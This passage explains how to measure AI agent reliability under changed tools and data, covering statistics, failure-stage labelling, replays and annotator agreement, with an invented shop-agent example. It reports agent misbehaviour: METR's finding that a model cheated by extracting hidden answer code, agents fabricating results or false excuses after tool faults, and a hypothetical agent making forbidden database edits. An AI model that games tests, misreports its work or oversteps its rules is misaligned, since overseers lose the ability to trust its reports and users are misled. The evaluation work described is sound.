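The request was also worded differently between versions, with the chat messages not mentioning tools and the others naming the tools to use. The study therefore measures the combined effect of having tools and receiving a more direct request to act. Gupta and colleagues also found that a signal associated with refusal in the models' internal activity was weaker with tools in four of the five models. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

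Scoring has to separate refusals from other failures to act. In chat, a model may reply that it has no access to customer records, which could mean that it would help if it did. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model declines because the request is harmful or not allowed, so a complaint about missing tools doesn't count. If it did, some models would appear to stop refusing when given tools, even though they had never refused in chat.

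The shop's tester could separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the wording by writing the address request in two ways, one that names the lookup tool and one that doesn't, and running each with and without the tool. Repeating the chat version several times would also show how often the model refuses one time and complies the next when nothing has changed.

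## Measuring the drop and its uncertainty

A shift test produces a grid of results, with a row for each task, a column for each setting and a 1 wherever the verifier recorded a success. The usual summaries start from the success rate s in each setting. As an illustration, suppose the shop agent succeeds in 80% of clean runs, 76% with renamed tools, 70% when `find_order` uses a new layout and 55% when the first call times out.

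| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop, new layout | s_clean − s_shifted | 80 − 70 = 10 points |
| Retention, new layout | s_shifted ÷ s_clean | 70 ÷ 80 = 87.5% |
| Worst-case score | lowest s in any version | 55% |
| Spread across versions | highest s − lowest s | 80 − 55 = 25 points |

Some papers subtract in the opposite order, so readers should check the sign. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* uses both orders. Its method section defines the gap as the original score minus the perturbed one, so a drop is positive. Its results tables give the average of the two perturbed scores minus the original, so AgentLM-14B's drop in WebShop appears as −57.44. Averaging can also hide a large difference between the two perturbations. GPT-5-mini's −18.5 in WebShop combines a loss of 2 points with synonyms and a loss of 35 with symbols.

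### Succeeding every time

A shop may care less about the average run than about whether the agent can handle the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this purpose in τ-bench. It is the probability that k runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give formulas for estimating both from m runs per task:

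pass^k = (1/N) × Σ [ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k) ]

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [ 1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k) ]

N is the number of tasks, cᵢ is the number of successes on task i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the agent cancels W1042 correctly in three of four runs, three of the six pairs of runs contain two successes, so the task's pass^2 is 0.5.

Raising the average success rate to the power k can greatly underestimate pass^k. The coding agent DeepSWE-preview, for example, solved 34.4% of tasks on average and had a pass^5 of 15.5%, whereas 0.344⁵ is 0.5%. The estimate is too low because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

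The choice of k also affects the size of the drop. If a shift lowers the success rate on every task from 95% to 90% (illustrative numbers), the drop is 5 points for single runs but 18 points for pass^5, which falls from 77% to 59%. Readers can't compare drops unless the tester states k.

### Fluctuation within and across versions

In OpenApps, Ullrich and colleagues measure how much of an agent's unreliability a test would miss if it used only one version of an app. For each task, they take the standard deviation of the rewards across runs in a fixed version, and then the standard deviation across runs in all versions together:

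ratio = std(rewards in a fixed version) ÷ std(rewards in all versions)

An agent that always succeeds with the light theme and always fails with the dark one has a ratio of 0, because all the variation comes from the theme. An agent that succeeds half the time in every version has a ratio of about 1. A high ratio means that changing the version adds little variation, but the agent may still be unreliable, as this one is. For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the overall deviation was more than twice the fixed-version deviation, so their ratios were below 0.5.

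Having few runs per version can lower the ratio even when the version makes no difference. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time in every version would have an expected ratio of roughly 0.5 with three runs in each of eight versions, because three runs often contain no success, which makes the estimated fixed-version deviation zero. Ullrich and colleagues used three random seeds per task for their success rates. For weak agents, their ratio is therefore less convincing evidence of sensitivity than large differences in success rates.

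### Scores for behaviour along the way

The exploration score and refusal rate described earlier are two of four measures with which Lv and colleagues supplement the success rate:

| Measure | Formula | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool error rate | invalid calls ÷ all calls | An agent that stops trying makes few errors |
| Active Exploration Score | e^−(n_old − 1) | An agent can abandon the old tool and still fail |
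| Refusal rate | correctly identified unsolvable tasks ÷ all unsolvable tasks | An agent that refuses everything scores 100% |
| Average tool chain length | calls on solvable tasks ÷ solvable tasks | Fewer calls can mean skipped checks |

Suppose the shop renames `cancel_order` to `end_order`. One agent finds the order, tries the old name, gets an error and then uses the new name. One of its three calls was invalid, so its tool error rate is 33%. Another agent has an error rate of 0% because it only looks up the order, but it then falsely tells the customer that the order has been cancelled.

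The exploration score is misleading when an agent reads the new description and never tries the old tool. The number of attempts with the outdated tool or value, n_old, is then 0, and the formula gives 2.72, although Lv and colleagues treat 1 as immediate adaptation. Capping the score at 1 would fix this. Interface Reliance, which measures an agent's preference for old names, also describes behaviour rather than success.

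### A paired example

Suppose the tester runs 200 different tasks once in each setting, and the agent succeeds on 160 in the clean shop and 140 in the shifted one.

| | Shifted success | Shifted failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean success** | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| **Clean failure** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The agent lost 30 tasks and gained 10, so the drop is 20 tasks, or 10 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference on each task. Here the difference d is 1 for a lost task, −1 for a gained task and 0 for the other 160. The standard error of the drop is

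SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

where d̄ is the average difference, 0.10. The sum comes to 38, so the standard error is 3.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 6 points either side of the drop, or roughly 4 to 16 points.

A tester who treated the two settings as unrelated groups of tasks would use

SE = √[ (0.8 × 0.2)/200 + (0.7 × 0.3)/200 ]

which is 4.3 points and gives an interval of 8.4 points either side. This is too wide because it ignores the overlap between the settings. An order that is easy to cancel in the clean shop is usually easy in the shifted one as well, and taking differences removes this shared variation in difficulty.

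The interval's width also depends on how many tasks changed outcome. If the agent had lost 20 tasks and gained none, the drop would still be 10 points, but the interval would extend only about 4 points either side. Readers can't calculate the interval from the two success rates alone, so a paper should also report how many tasks were lost and how many were gained.

McNemar's test uses the same two numbers to check whether the drop could be due to chance. The 160 tasks with the same outcome in both settings are no help in deciding which setting is harder. If the shift had no effect on the success rate, each of the other 40 tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 is about 0.002. The usual approximation,

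χ² = (lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = 20² / 40 = 10

gives a similar answer.

A large p-value doesn't show that the agent is robust, since a small test can miss a real drop. To claim that a shift does no important harm, a tester should first decide how large a drop would matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such bounds in advance. If the shop could tolerate a loss of 3 points, the whole interval for the drop would have to lie below 3. If tasks were lost and gained at the same rates as in this example, an interval extending 3 points either side of the estimate would require about 800 tasks.

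### Repeated runs

Some of the 30 lost tasks may have nothing to do with the shift. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing each task in both settings, then in 200 pairs of single runs it will lose about 32 tasks and gain about 32 by chance. The excess of losses over gains is evidence of a drop, but it doesn't show which tasks the shift broke. To identify those, the tester has to run each task several times in each setting.

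Bjarnason and colleagues measured this randomness with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across runs of the benchmark. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of the benchmark and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points may not hold for other tasks, so testers should estimate their own.

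Setting the temperature to zero doesn't eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points in some configurations, which they attribute partly to how servers process requests. Temperature can also change how well the agent performs. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A test at temperature zero therefore measures the deployed agent's performance only if the shop will also deploy it at zero.

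Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which is the variation between runs of the same task, from data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. Averaging repeated runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise, which can only be reduced by adding tasks.

Miller gives an example in which tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running each task twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The gain can be larger for paired comparisons, because pairing removes much of the data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of 11 points between two typical models, and a paired one can detect 8 points. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated runs lowers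 this to 2 to 4 points.

The tester can combine the two methods by averaging each task's runs within each setting and then subtracting the shifted average from the clean one. If the agent cancels W1042 in four of five clean runs and two of five shifted runs, then d is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The standard-error formula stays the same, and n is still the number of tasks. Counting 200 tasks with five runs each as 1,000 independent results would make the interval far too narrow.

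### Related tasks and many kinds of edit

Suppose the 200 tasks were really 50 cancellation requests, each in four wordings. If the agent struggles with one wording of a request, it will probably struggle with the others, so the test contains less information than 200 separate tasks would. The standard error then has to add up the deviations within each source task before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄) )² ]

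where c runs over the source tasks. If the four wordings nearly always behaved alike, the interval in the example would widen from 6 points either side to almost 12, and the test could no longer rule out a drop of zero. In real data from reading tests with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correction could triple the standard error. *AgentRobustBench*, which derives many perturbed samples from each clean task, has the same structure.

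Testers can also handle related tasks by resampling. They draw 50 source tasks at random with replacement, keep all the wordings of each, recalculate the drop, and repeat this a few thousand times. The method works for retention as well as for drops. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions to handle paraphrases.

Testing many kinds of edit increases the chance of a false alarm. With 22 harmless edits and a threshold of p < 0.05 for each, the chance that at least one appears harmful is 68% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0023 here. The drop in the example, with an exact p-value of 0.0022, would only just pass. Holm's less strict method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/22, the next with 0.05/21 and so on, stopping at the first that fails.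 If the same tasks appear in every version, a tester can first check whether the versions differ at all, using the repeated-measures analysis in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026).

The worst-case score has a similar problem because it selects the lowest result, which may be low partly by chance. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 70% in all eight versions of an app, and the tester does 50 independent runs in each. The lowest of the eight scores will be about 61% on average. Testing the apparently worst version again and reporting only the new runs removes this bias. A fair comparison of worst-case scores also requires testing each agent on the same number of versions, with the same number of runs.

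### Unequal baselines

Suppose a shift lowers agent A's success rate from 80% to 70% and agent B's from 50% to 40%. The choice of measure determines which agent's performance seems to have dropped more.

| Measure | A: 80% to 70% | B: 50% to 40% | More harm to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 10 points | 10 points | neither |
| Retention | 87.5% | 80% | B |
| Odds ratio, clean to shifted | 4 ÷ 2.33 = 1.71 | 1 ÷ 0.67 = 1.50 | A |
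| Increase in failures | 50% | 20% | A |

The odds are the number of successes per failure. A's odds fall from 4 to 2.33, a factor of 1.71. All of these measures are valid. A shop with 1,000 cancellations a day would get 100 extra failures from either agent, so the drop best measures its extra workload. Retention measures the share of an agent's successes that remains overall, and a team that reviews every failure may care most that A's failures grew by half. Because different ratios can rank the same agents in opposite orders, a paper that gives a ratio should also give both success rates.

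A very low baseline also makes a drop hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL solved 8% of the tasks in OpenApps' default version, so no edit could have lowered its score by more than 8 points, and a small drop is weak evidence of robustness. Its retention would be erratic too, because the denominator is so small.

Some testers try to equalise baselines by keeping only the tasks that the agent solved in its clean run. This can produce an apparent drop even when the shift does no harm. For example, an agent with an 80% chance of solving every task in either setting would score 100% on the selected clean runs but about 80% when it tries the same tasks in the shifted setting. The tester can avoid this by using one set of clean runs to choose the tasks and a second set to measure the baseline.

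### Two published reliability measures

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a form of retention to measure robustness:

R = min( accuracy under perturbation ÷ clean accuracy, 1 )

They calculate R separately for tool faults, changes to the environment and rephrased requests, then average the three. They also measure outcome consistency by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and an agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36.

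Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, the latest of which include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each request, and injected faults with probability 0.2. They also changed the environment's naming conventions and the formats of its data and responses.

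Most models scored close to 1 for both tool faults and environment changes. Scores for rephrased requests varied much more, and outcome consistency was low for every model. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability, with more progress on τ-bench than on GAIA.

These results seem to contradict *AgentRobustBench*, where runtime errors did much more damage than edits to the wording. The models, faults and answer keys all differ, and several of the benchmark's errors gave an agent little reason to retry. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice. A score near 1 for faults therefore applies only to these faults at this rate, in the one harness they used for each benchmark.

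The cap at 1 also biases averages downward. If noise alone gives one model a ratio of 1.05 and another 0.95, their average is 1.00 without the cap and 0.975 with it, so two unaffected models appear slightly fragile. The ratio also depends on the baseline, although it is meant to separate reliability from capability. The same 10-point drop would give agent A a score of 0.875 and agent B a score of 0.80. Averaging the three ratios can also hide a weakness, since 1.00, 1.00 and 0.70 average to 0.90.

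*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repetition, rewording and faults in a single function, R(k, ε, λ), which is the average pass^k when edits to the request have intensity ε and tool faults have intensity λ. At ε = 0.1, the benchmark swaps in synonyms and changes date formats and the order of the customer's conditions. At ε = 0.2, it adds distractions, paraphrases and mid-task corrections. At λ = 0.2, between 15% and 20% of tool calls fail.

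The function can test whether two kinds of stress do more damage together than separately, but the experiment is small. It has 20 tasks, two runs per configuration, two older models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and two ways of organising the agent. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.88% to 88.12% as ε rose from 0 to 0.2, a drop of 8.8 percentage points that the paper calls an "8.8% decline". Gupta reports a rate of 84.0% when faults were added as well.

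The paper also describes the 96.88% inconsistently. In the abstract it is the single-run success rate, but in a figure caption it is the rate of success on both of two runs. The number of runs supports the single-run reading. Each level of ε had 160 runs per model, half of them with faults, and 155 successes out of 160 is 96.88%, whereas no whole number of successes out of 80 pairs gives that percentage. If the single-run reading is right, the supposed fault-free baseline includes runs with faults.

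Gupta also concludes that rate limits did more damage than other faults. With rate limits alone, 75 of 80 runs succeeded (93.75%), compared with 77 of 80 (96.25%) with a mixture of faults. A difference of two runs is far too small to rank the faults.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

These calculations assume that each run is clearly a success or a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence. They would count a system as behaving reliably when it notices that its reasoning lacks support and hands the problem to a person. A test that requires a completed cancellation would score that handoff as a failure.

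An evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, shows how much such a rule can matter. METR measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

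| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR considers none of them a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

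The choice of scoring rule can reverse the sign of a drop. Suppose the shop agent sometimes edits the order database directly, which the shop's rules forbid, and does so more often when `cancel_order` has a new name. Say that out of 100 tasks, it completes 70 within the rules and 10 through forbidden edits in the clean shop, and 60 within the rules and 25 through forbidden edits in the shifted one. The success rate falls by 10 points if forbidden edits count as failures, but rises by 5 points if they count as successes.

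| Treatment of forbidden edits | Clean | Shifted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Count as successes | 80% | 85% | −5 points |
| Discard | 70 of 90, or 78% | 60 of 75, or 80% | −2 points |

Runs with forbidden edits should count as failures if the claim is that the agent can cancel orders within the shop's rules. The tester should decide how to count these runs before running the agent, and should publish the number of forbidden edits in each setting. Discarding a run also breaks the pairing, so the tester has to remove that task from the other setting as well.

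## Finding where failures begin and reporting them

The shop's engineers can tell from a 10-point drop that the new record layout did harm, but not what to fix. They may need to rewrite a tool description if the agent picks the wrong tool, or change the record if the agent misreads it. A tester can narrow down the cause by checking each stage of a tool call and noting the earliest one that went wrong.

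| Stage | What the tester checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | The agent called the right tool | It calls `hold_order` |
| Schema use | The call has the arguments that the tool requires | It leaves out `reason` |
| Argument values | The values are correct | It writes W1024 for W1042 |
| Handling of the result | The agent read the result correctly | It takes the payment's status for the order's |
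| Final success | The task is done | W1042 is still pending |

An agent that wrongly calls a subscription tool will also fill in the wrong arguments, so scoring only the arguments would place the failure at the wrong stage.

### Stage labels in ToolRobustBench

Zheng and colleagues built ToolRobustBench around these five stages. They wrote 40 simulated tools with fixed outputs, sampled 16 for the main experiment and gave seven models 48 clean tasks. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini. The four families of edits contain 14 subtypes, each in a light, medium and heavy version, and every family has its own set of clean runs:

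7 × (4 × 48 + 14 × 3 × 48) = 15,456 instances

The table shows how the models did on the edited instances, compared with 97.9% success on the clean ones.

| Family | Subtypes | Success | Most common primary error | Cascades, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | names, descriptions, similar tools | 91.8% | wrong tool | 35.2% |
| User intent | indirect, vague, distracting or conflicting requests | 77.3% | wrong tool | 10.8% |
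| Runtime environment | unavailable service, unstable results, poor error messages | 68.8% | runtime failure | 63.8% |
| Tool output | new structure, missing evidence, wrong values, competing answers | 45.5% | incorrect argument | 0.3% |

Altered tool output was the main bottleneck for all seven models, and none reached 60% success on it. The missing-evidence subtype explains part of this, since success there was only 14.2% and some of the heavy versions may have had no recoverable answer. But the other three subtypes still average about 56%, lower than any other family, so the finding doesn't depend on the missing-evidence cases.

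A fixed program assigns the error labels. It finds the observed error by checking, in order, whether the model made a call, used a valid format, named an existing tool, chose the right one, supplied the required arguments, gave them the right values and completed the task. Each family of edits has a list of errors it may cause at later stages. If the observed error is on that list, the program records the error at the earliest compatible stage as the primary error. A cascade is a failure whose observed and primary errors differ. For example, after an edit to tool names, the program may trace an incorrect argument back to a wrong choice of tool.

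This rule uses the tester's knowledge of the edit, so the same mistake could get different labels after different edits. Wrong-tool errors make up 89.1% of failures after interface edits, but the program had relabelled about a third of all failures in that family. The label "incorrect argument" is also confusing, because after an edit to tool output it usually means that the model reported the wrong result, even though its original call may have been fine.

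The runtime results also conflict with the paper's explanation of them. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the cascade rate is high because late runtime feedback exposes earlier mistakes in choosing a tool or its arguments. But their program recorded a runtime failure as the primary error in 97.6% of these cases, so it rarely traced the failure to an earlier mistake.

To test the labels, they checked whether correcting the blamed stage would have rescued each of 98 failed instances. It would have rescued 71, but 48 of the 98 had only one failing check, so correcting it was bound to work. Correcting the blamed stage would have rescued 23 of the other 50.

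They also tried two fixes on GPT-5.4 mini. Adding clear aliases beside the edited tool names raised its success from 21 of 30 tasks to all 30, though this largely undoes the edit. On tasks with edited requests, step-by-step instructions for filling in arguments did not change its success rate, which stayed at 21 of 30. This fits the failure labels for such requests, which are mostly tool-selection errors.

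Results from single edits poorly predicted results from combined edits. Across five pairs of medium-strength edits, success averaged 44.8% with both edits applied, compared with 62.1% with only the harder edit of each pair.

### Tracing one failed run

ToolRobustBench covers one tool call at a time. In a longer run, the tester also has to find the step where the failure began. Here is an invented failure with the new record layout, next to a clean run of the same task:

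| Step | Clean run | Shifted run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls `find_order("W1042")` and sees that the order is pending | Asks the customer to confirm the order number, and the customer does |
| 2 | Calls `cancel_order("W1042", "no longer needed")` | Calls `find_order("W1042")` and receives the record in the new layout |
| 3 | Tells the customer that the order is cancelled | Tells the customer that the order is processed and it is too late to cancel |
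| 4 | | Repeats this when the customer objects, and the run ends |

The runs first differ at step 1, before the agent has seen the new layout, so the layout can't have caused that difference. Agents often vary from run to run. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks and found that two fault-free runs of the same model and task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. So an early difference, such as those Shi and colleagues counted between two notations, may be harmless or due to chance.

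To find the first wrong step, the tester needs a definition of a mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses three conditions. The agent must commit to a decision, the decision must be wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it must lead away from any path that could still solve the task. Step 3 is the first to meet all three. The agent had chosen the right tool and arguments, so the failure began with how it handled the result.

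The tester can now restore the database and conversation to the end of step 2 and continue from there. One replay could succeed or fail by chance, so in this illustration the tester runs each version 20 times:

| Change before the agent continues | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 5 of 20 |
| The tester supplies the correct call to `cancel_order` | 19 of 20 |
| The tester restores the old record layout | 17 of 20 |

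The unchanged version is the control, since the agent sometimes succeeds on a second try. Supplying the correct call shows that the run was still recoverable after step 2 and that the decision at step 3 mattered. It doesn't show why the agent made the wrong decision, and a high success rate is unsurprising because the correct call completes most of the remaining task. Restoring the old layout gives better evidence about the shift, because the agent still has to decide for itself. In this run, the new layout was the main cause of the failure, but other failed runs may have other causes.

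*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) provides software for these replays. Shah warns that when a tester has the agent redo an early step, the agent also makes all the later decisions again, so a harmless early step can seem important. His rule is to blame the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. In the shop, that could be step 4, if the agent might have checked the record again when the customer objected. Under Rahman and colleagues' definition, the failure begins at step 3, so a tester should say which rule they used. Shah tested his method against known causes only in small artificial examples.

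Replaying from many steps can reveal failures that have no single cause. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, estimate

V(hₜ) = the probability of success when the agent continues from history hₜ with its remaining steps

A large fall in V from one step to the next shows where the agent went wrong. Shen and colleagues measured these falls in 47 failed runs of a coding agent, using an average of 331 restarts per run. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the total fall in V.

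They also asked four OpenAI models to read the failed runs and mark the first mistake. At 66% of the marked steps, the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall. A human annotator did little better, as the chance didn't fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested. A step can look like a mistake without lowering the agent's chance of success, so a label based only on reading the log is a hypothesis to test by replaying the run.

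### Four outcomes that a failure rate merges

Two agents can fail at the same stage for different reasons. A single failure rate combines at least these four outcomes:

| Outcome | Example in the shop | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Could not do it | The agent understands the new format but keeps sending invalid calls | It still fails in repeated runs after the tester points out the change, and a hand-written solution works |
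| Did not notice the change | It takes the payment's status for the order's | Its answer follows from the misreading, the log has no sign of doubt, and it succeeds once the tester points out the change |
| Noticed and invented a result | It writes that `cancel_order` failed, then tells the customer that the order is cancelled | The log shows that it noticed, and no tool result supports its claim |
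| Competently did the wrong thing | It reads that an order is processed and cancels it anyway | It read the record correctly, made valid calls and chose the same way in other tasks where the two goals conflict |

Goal misgeneralization belongs in the last row, but so does an agent that misunderstood the shop's policy.

Studies often merge the two middle outcomes. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected faults while four agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server. They classed 17.3% of 2,100 runs with injected faults as fabrication, meaning that the agent presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. In one example, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. The agent had failed to notice that the data were incomplete, but it hadn't invented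 anything.

Partial results like this one led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the agent lacked permission to read a file. In most of the permission failures, the agent honestly reported the problem.

A program can help distinguish values the agent invented from errors it made by failing to notice bad data. It does this by searching the tool results for the values in the agent's answer. A value that appears in none of them may be invented. The program also has to recompute totals, since a correct sum may not appear in any result. The 32,000 would pass both checks because it follows from the rows the agent received, which is good evidence that the agent trusted bad data.

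Noticing is hard to measure because an agent may notice a problem without mentioning it. Kraishan counts only what the agent wrote. By that measure, agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of cases and a plausible wrong value as one in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean cases, where the call had succeeded, so noticing rates, like success rates, should be compared with the rate on clean cases.

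An agent can also be dishonest about why it failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash unusable tool results and counted both unsupported values and false excuses as dishonest. With their main prompt, the dishonesty rate was 0% when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% when it reported success and returned "[REDACTED]". An annotator needs the tool's description as well as the conversation to recognise a false excuse. For example, "I am not able to cancel orders" is false if the description of `cancel_order` shows that the agent can cancel orders and the call only timed out.

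### How far annotators agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when one label is rare. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a model judge and a person agreed on 77% of verdicts about simulated users, but κ was only 0.142 because the person had passed 90 of the 100 cases.

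| Judgement | Annotators | κ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, fabricated or honest failure, given the true answer | two models | 0.91 | Kaynar and colleagues |
| Type of behaviour, such as a retry loop | two models | 0.58 | Kaynar and colleagues |
| Whether a run contains a mistake | two people | 0.77 | Rahman and colleagues |
| Which step is the first mistake | two people | 0.73 | Rahman and colleagues |
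| Broad family of a mistake | two models | 0.66 | Rahman and colleagues |
| Exact category of a mistake | two models | 0.30 | Rahman and colleagues |
| Whether the agent noticed a problem | a person and a model | 0.69 | Kraishan |
| No reaction, noticed, or noticed and explained away | a person and a model | 0.47 | Kraishan |

Agreement is high when annotators compare an answer with the truth and much lower when they have to explain the agent's behaviour. Kraishan's last figure suggests that annotators may also disagree when applying the four-outcome scheme, which depends on a similar distinction. People also find fine-grained labels hard to apply consistently. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), agreement between two people applying 17 error codes was only 0.472, slightly lower than a model's agreement with them, at 0.538. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), agreement was higher between two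 rounds of human labels (0.66) than between a model and the final human labels (0.51).

Invented values are especially hard to spot in long logs. When four experts in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tried, their agreement with each other was 0.398 on a version of kappa for several annotators. A model judge's agreement with their majority vote was higher, at 0.707, probably because voting removes some individual errors. A high score against a majority vote can therefore hide frequent disagreement among the annotators.

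Agreement between annotators also doesn't make a label correct. Two people may agree on the first mistake and both be wrong about its effect, which only a replay can test. Models are unreliable substitutes for people here, since the best of the six frontier judges tested by Rahman and colleagues found the human-labelled first mistake in less than a third of runs. For the shop, two people could label a random sample separately, with "unclear" as an option, and report κ for each label. They should also report how many cases they left out. For example, Zheng and colleagues' human audit gives a κ of 0.755 for the primary error, but that figure covers only 86 of the 140 audited records.

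### What to report

A report should let another tester repeat the comparison and check its main claim. The harness entry needs more than a name and version number. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that moving an error out of the tool's message, without adding guidance, made two small models much less likely to stop calling a tool after an unrecoverable error. The system prompt also matters, so the report should identify its exact version, as Sethi and colleagues did. They measured dishonesty rates of about 12% with one agent framework's standard prompt and 25% with another's, although the two tests also used different procedures.

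Excluding runs can also change the result. Kaynar and colleagues kept runs in which the fault never fired, which dilutes the measured effect. Kraishan excluded such runs and analysed 1,694 of 1,920. This limits the analysis to agents that encountered the fault, but it makes the sample depend on what the agents did. A tester can publish results with and without these runs. Changes of plan also belong in the report. Shen and colleagues disclose that they added one model judge after looking at six runs.

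The template below continues the example of 200 cancellation tasks. All the entries are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | ShopModel-8B, version of 1 September 2026, temperature 0.7 |
| Harness | ShopHarness 2.3 in both settings, 20-step limit, errors returned as tool messages, full system prompt attached |
| Known training exposure | The team did not fine-tune on this shop; the developer's training data are secret |
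| Perturbation | `find_order` returns a nested record instead of a flat one, with the same facts; both versions attached |
| Seed | 17 for the simulated customer; the model's provider offers no seed |
| Expected response | Cancel the order for the stated reason and change nothing else, as in the clean setting |
| Clean and shifted scores | 160 of 200 (80%) and 140 of 200 (70%); 30 tasks lost, 10 gained |
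| Drop and 95% interval | 10 points, 4 to 16 |
| Runs excluded | 4 further tasks, removed from both settings after a server crash; 6 shifted runs that never called `find_order` stay in |
| Failure stages, clean | tool selection 6, schema use 2, argument values 12, handling of the result 20 |
| Failure stages, shifted | tool selection 5, schema use 3, argument values 12, handling of the result 40 |
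| Outcomes of the 40 shifted failures in handling the result | did not notice 24, could not do it 8, invented a result 3, did the wrong thing 1, unclear 4; κ = 0.71 between two people |
| Sample trajectories | 10 failures and 5 successes from each setting, chosen at random, plus the W1042 replays |

The stage counts are most useful when the clean and shifted runs are compared. Of the 60 failures in the shifted runs, 40 occurred in handling the result, but the clean runs already had 20 failures of that kind. The increase of 20 matches the overall drop, and the other stages barely changed. Selecting the sample trajectories at random matters because readers can't tell whether a hand-picked failure is typical.

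The same results could appear under either of these headlines:

| Misleading | Supported |
|---|---|
| "AI agents can't handle changing data: failures soar 50%" | "New record layout cuts one shop agent's success from 80% to 70% in 200 cancellation tasks" |

The 50% increase is correct, since failures rose from 40 to 60, but without the success rates it sounds like a collapse. "Can't handle" is wrong because the agent still completed 140 tasks. Judging by the labels, it seems to have overlooked the new layout more often than it was unable to use it. The test also covered only one model and one layout, so it doesn't support a claim about AI agents and changing data in general. The first sentence under the supported headline should give the interval for the drop, 4 to 16 points, because a 4-point drop might not justify delaying the new layout and a 16-point drop probably would.
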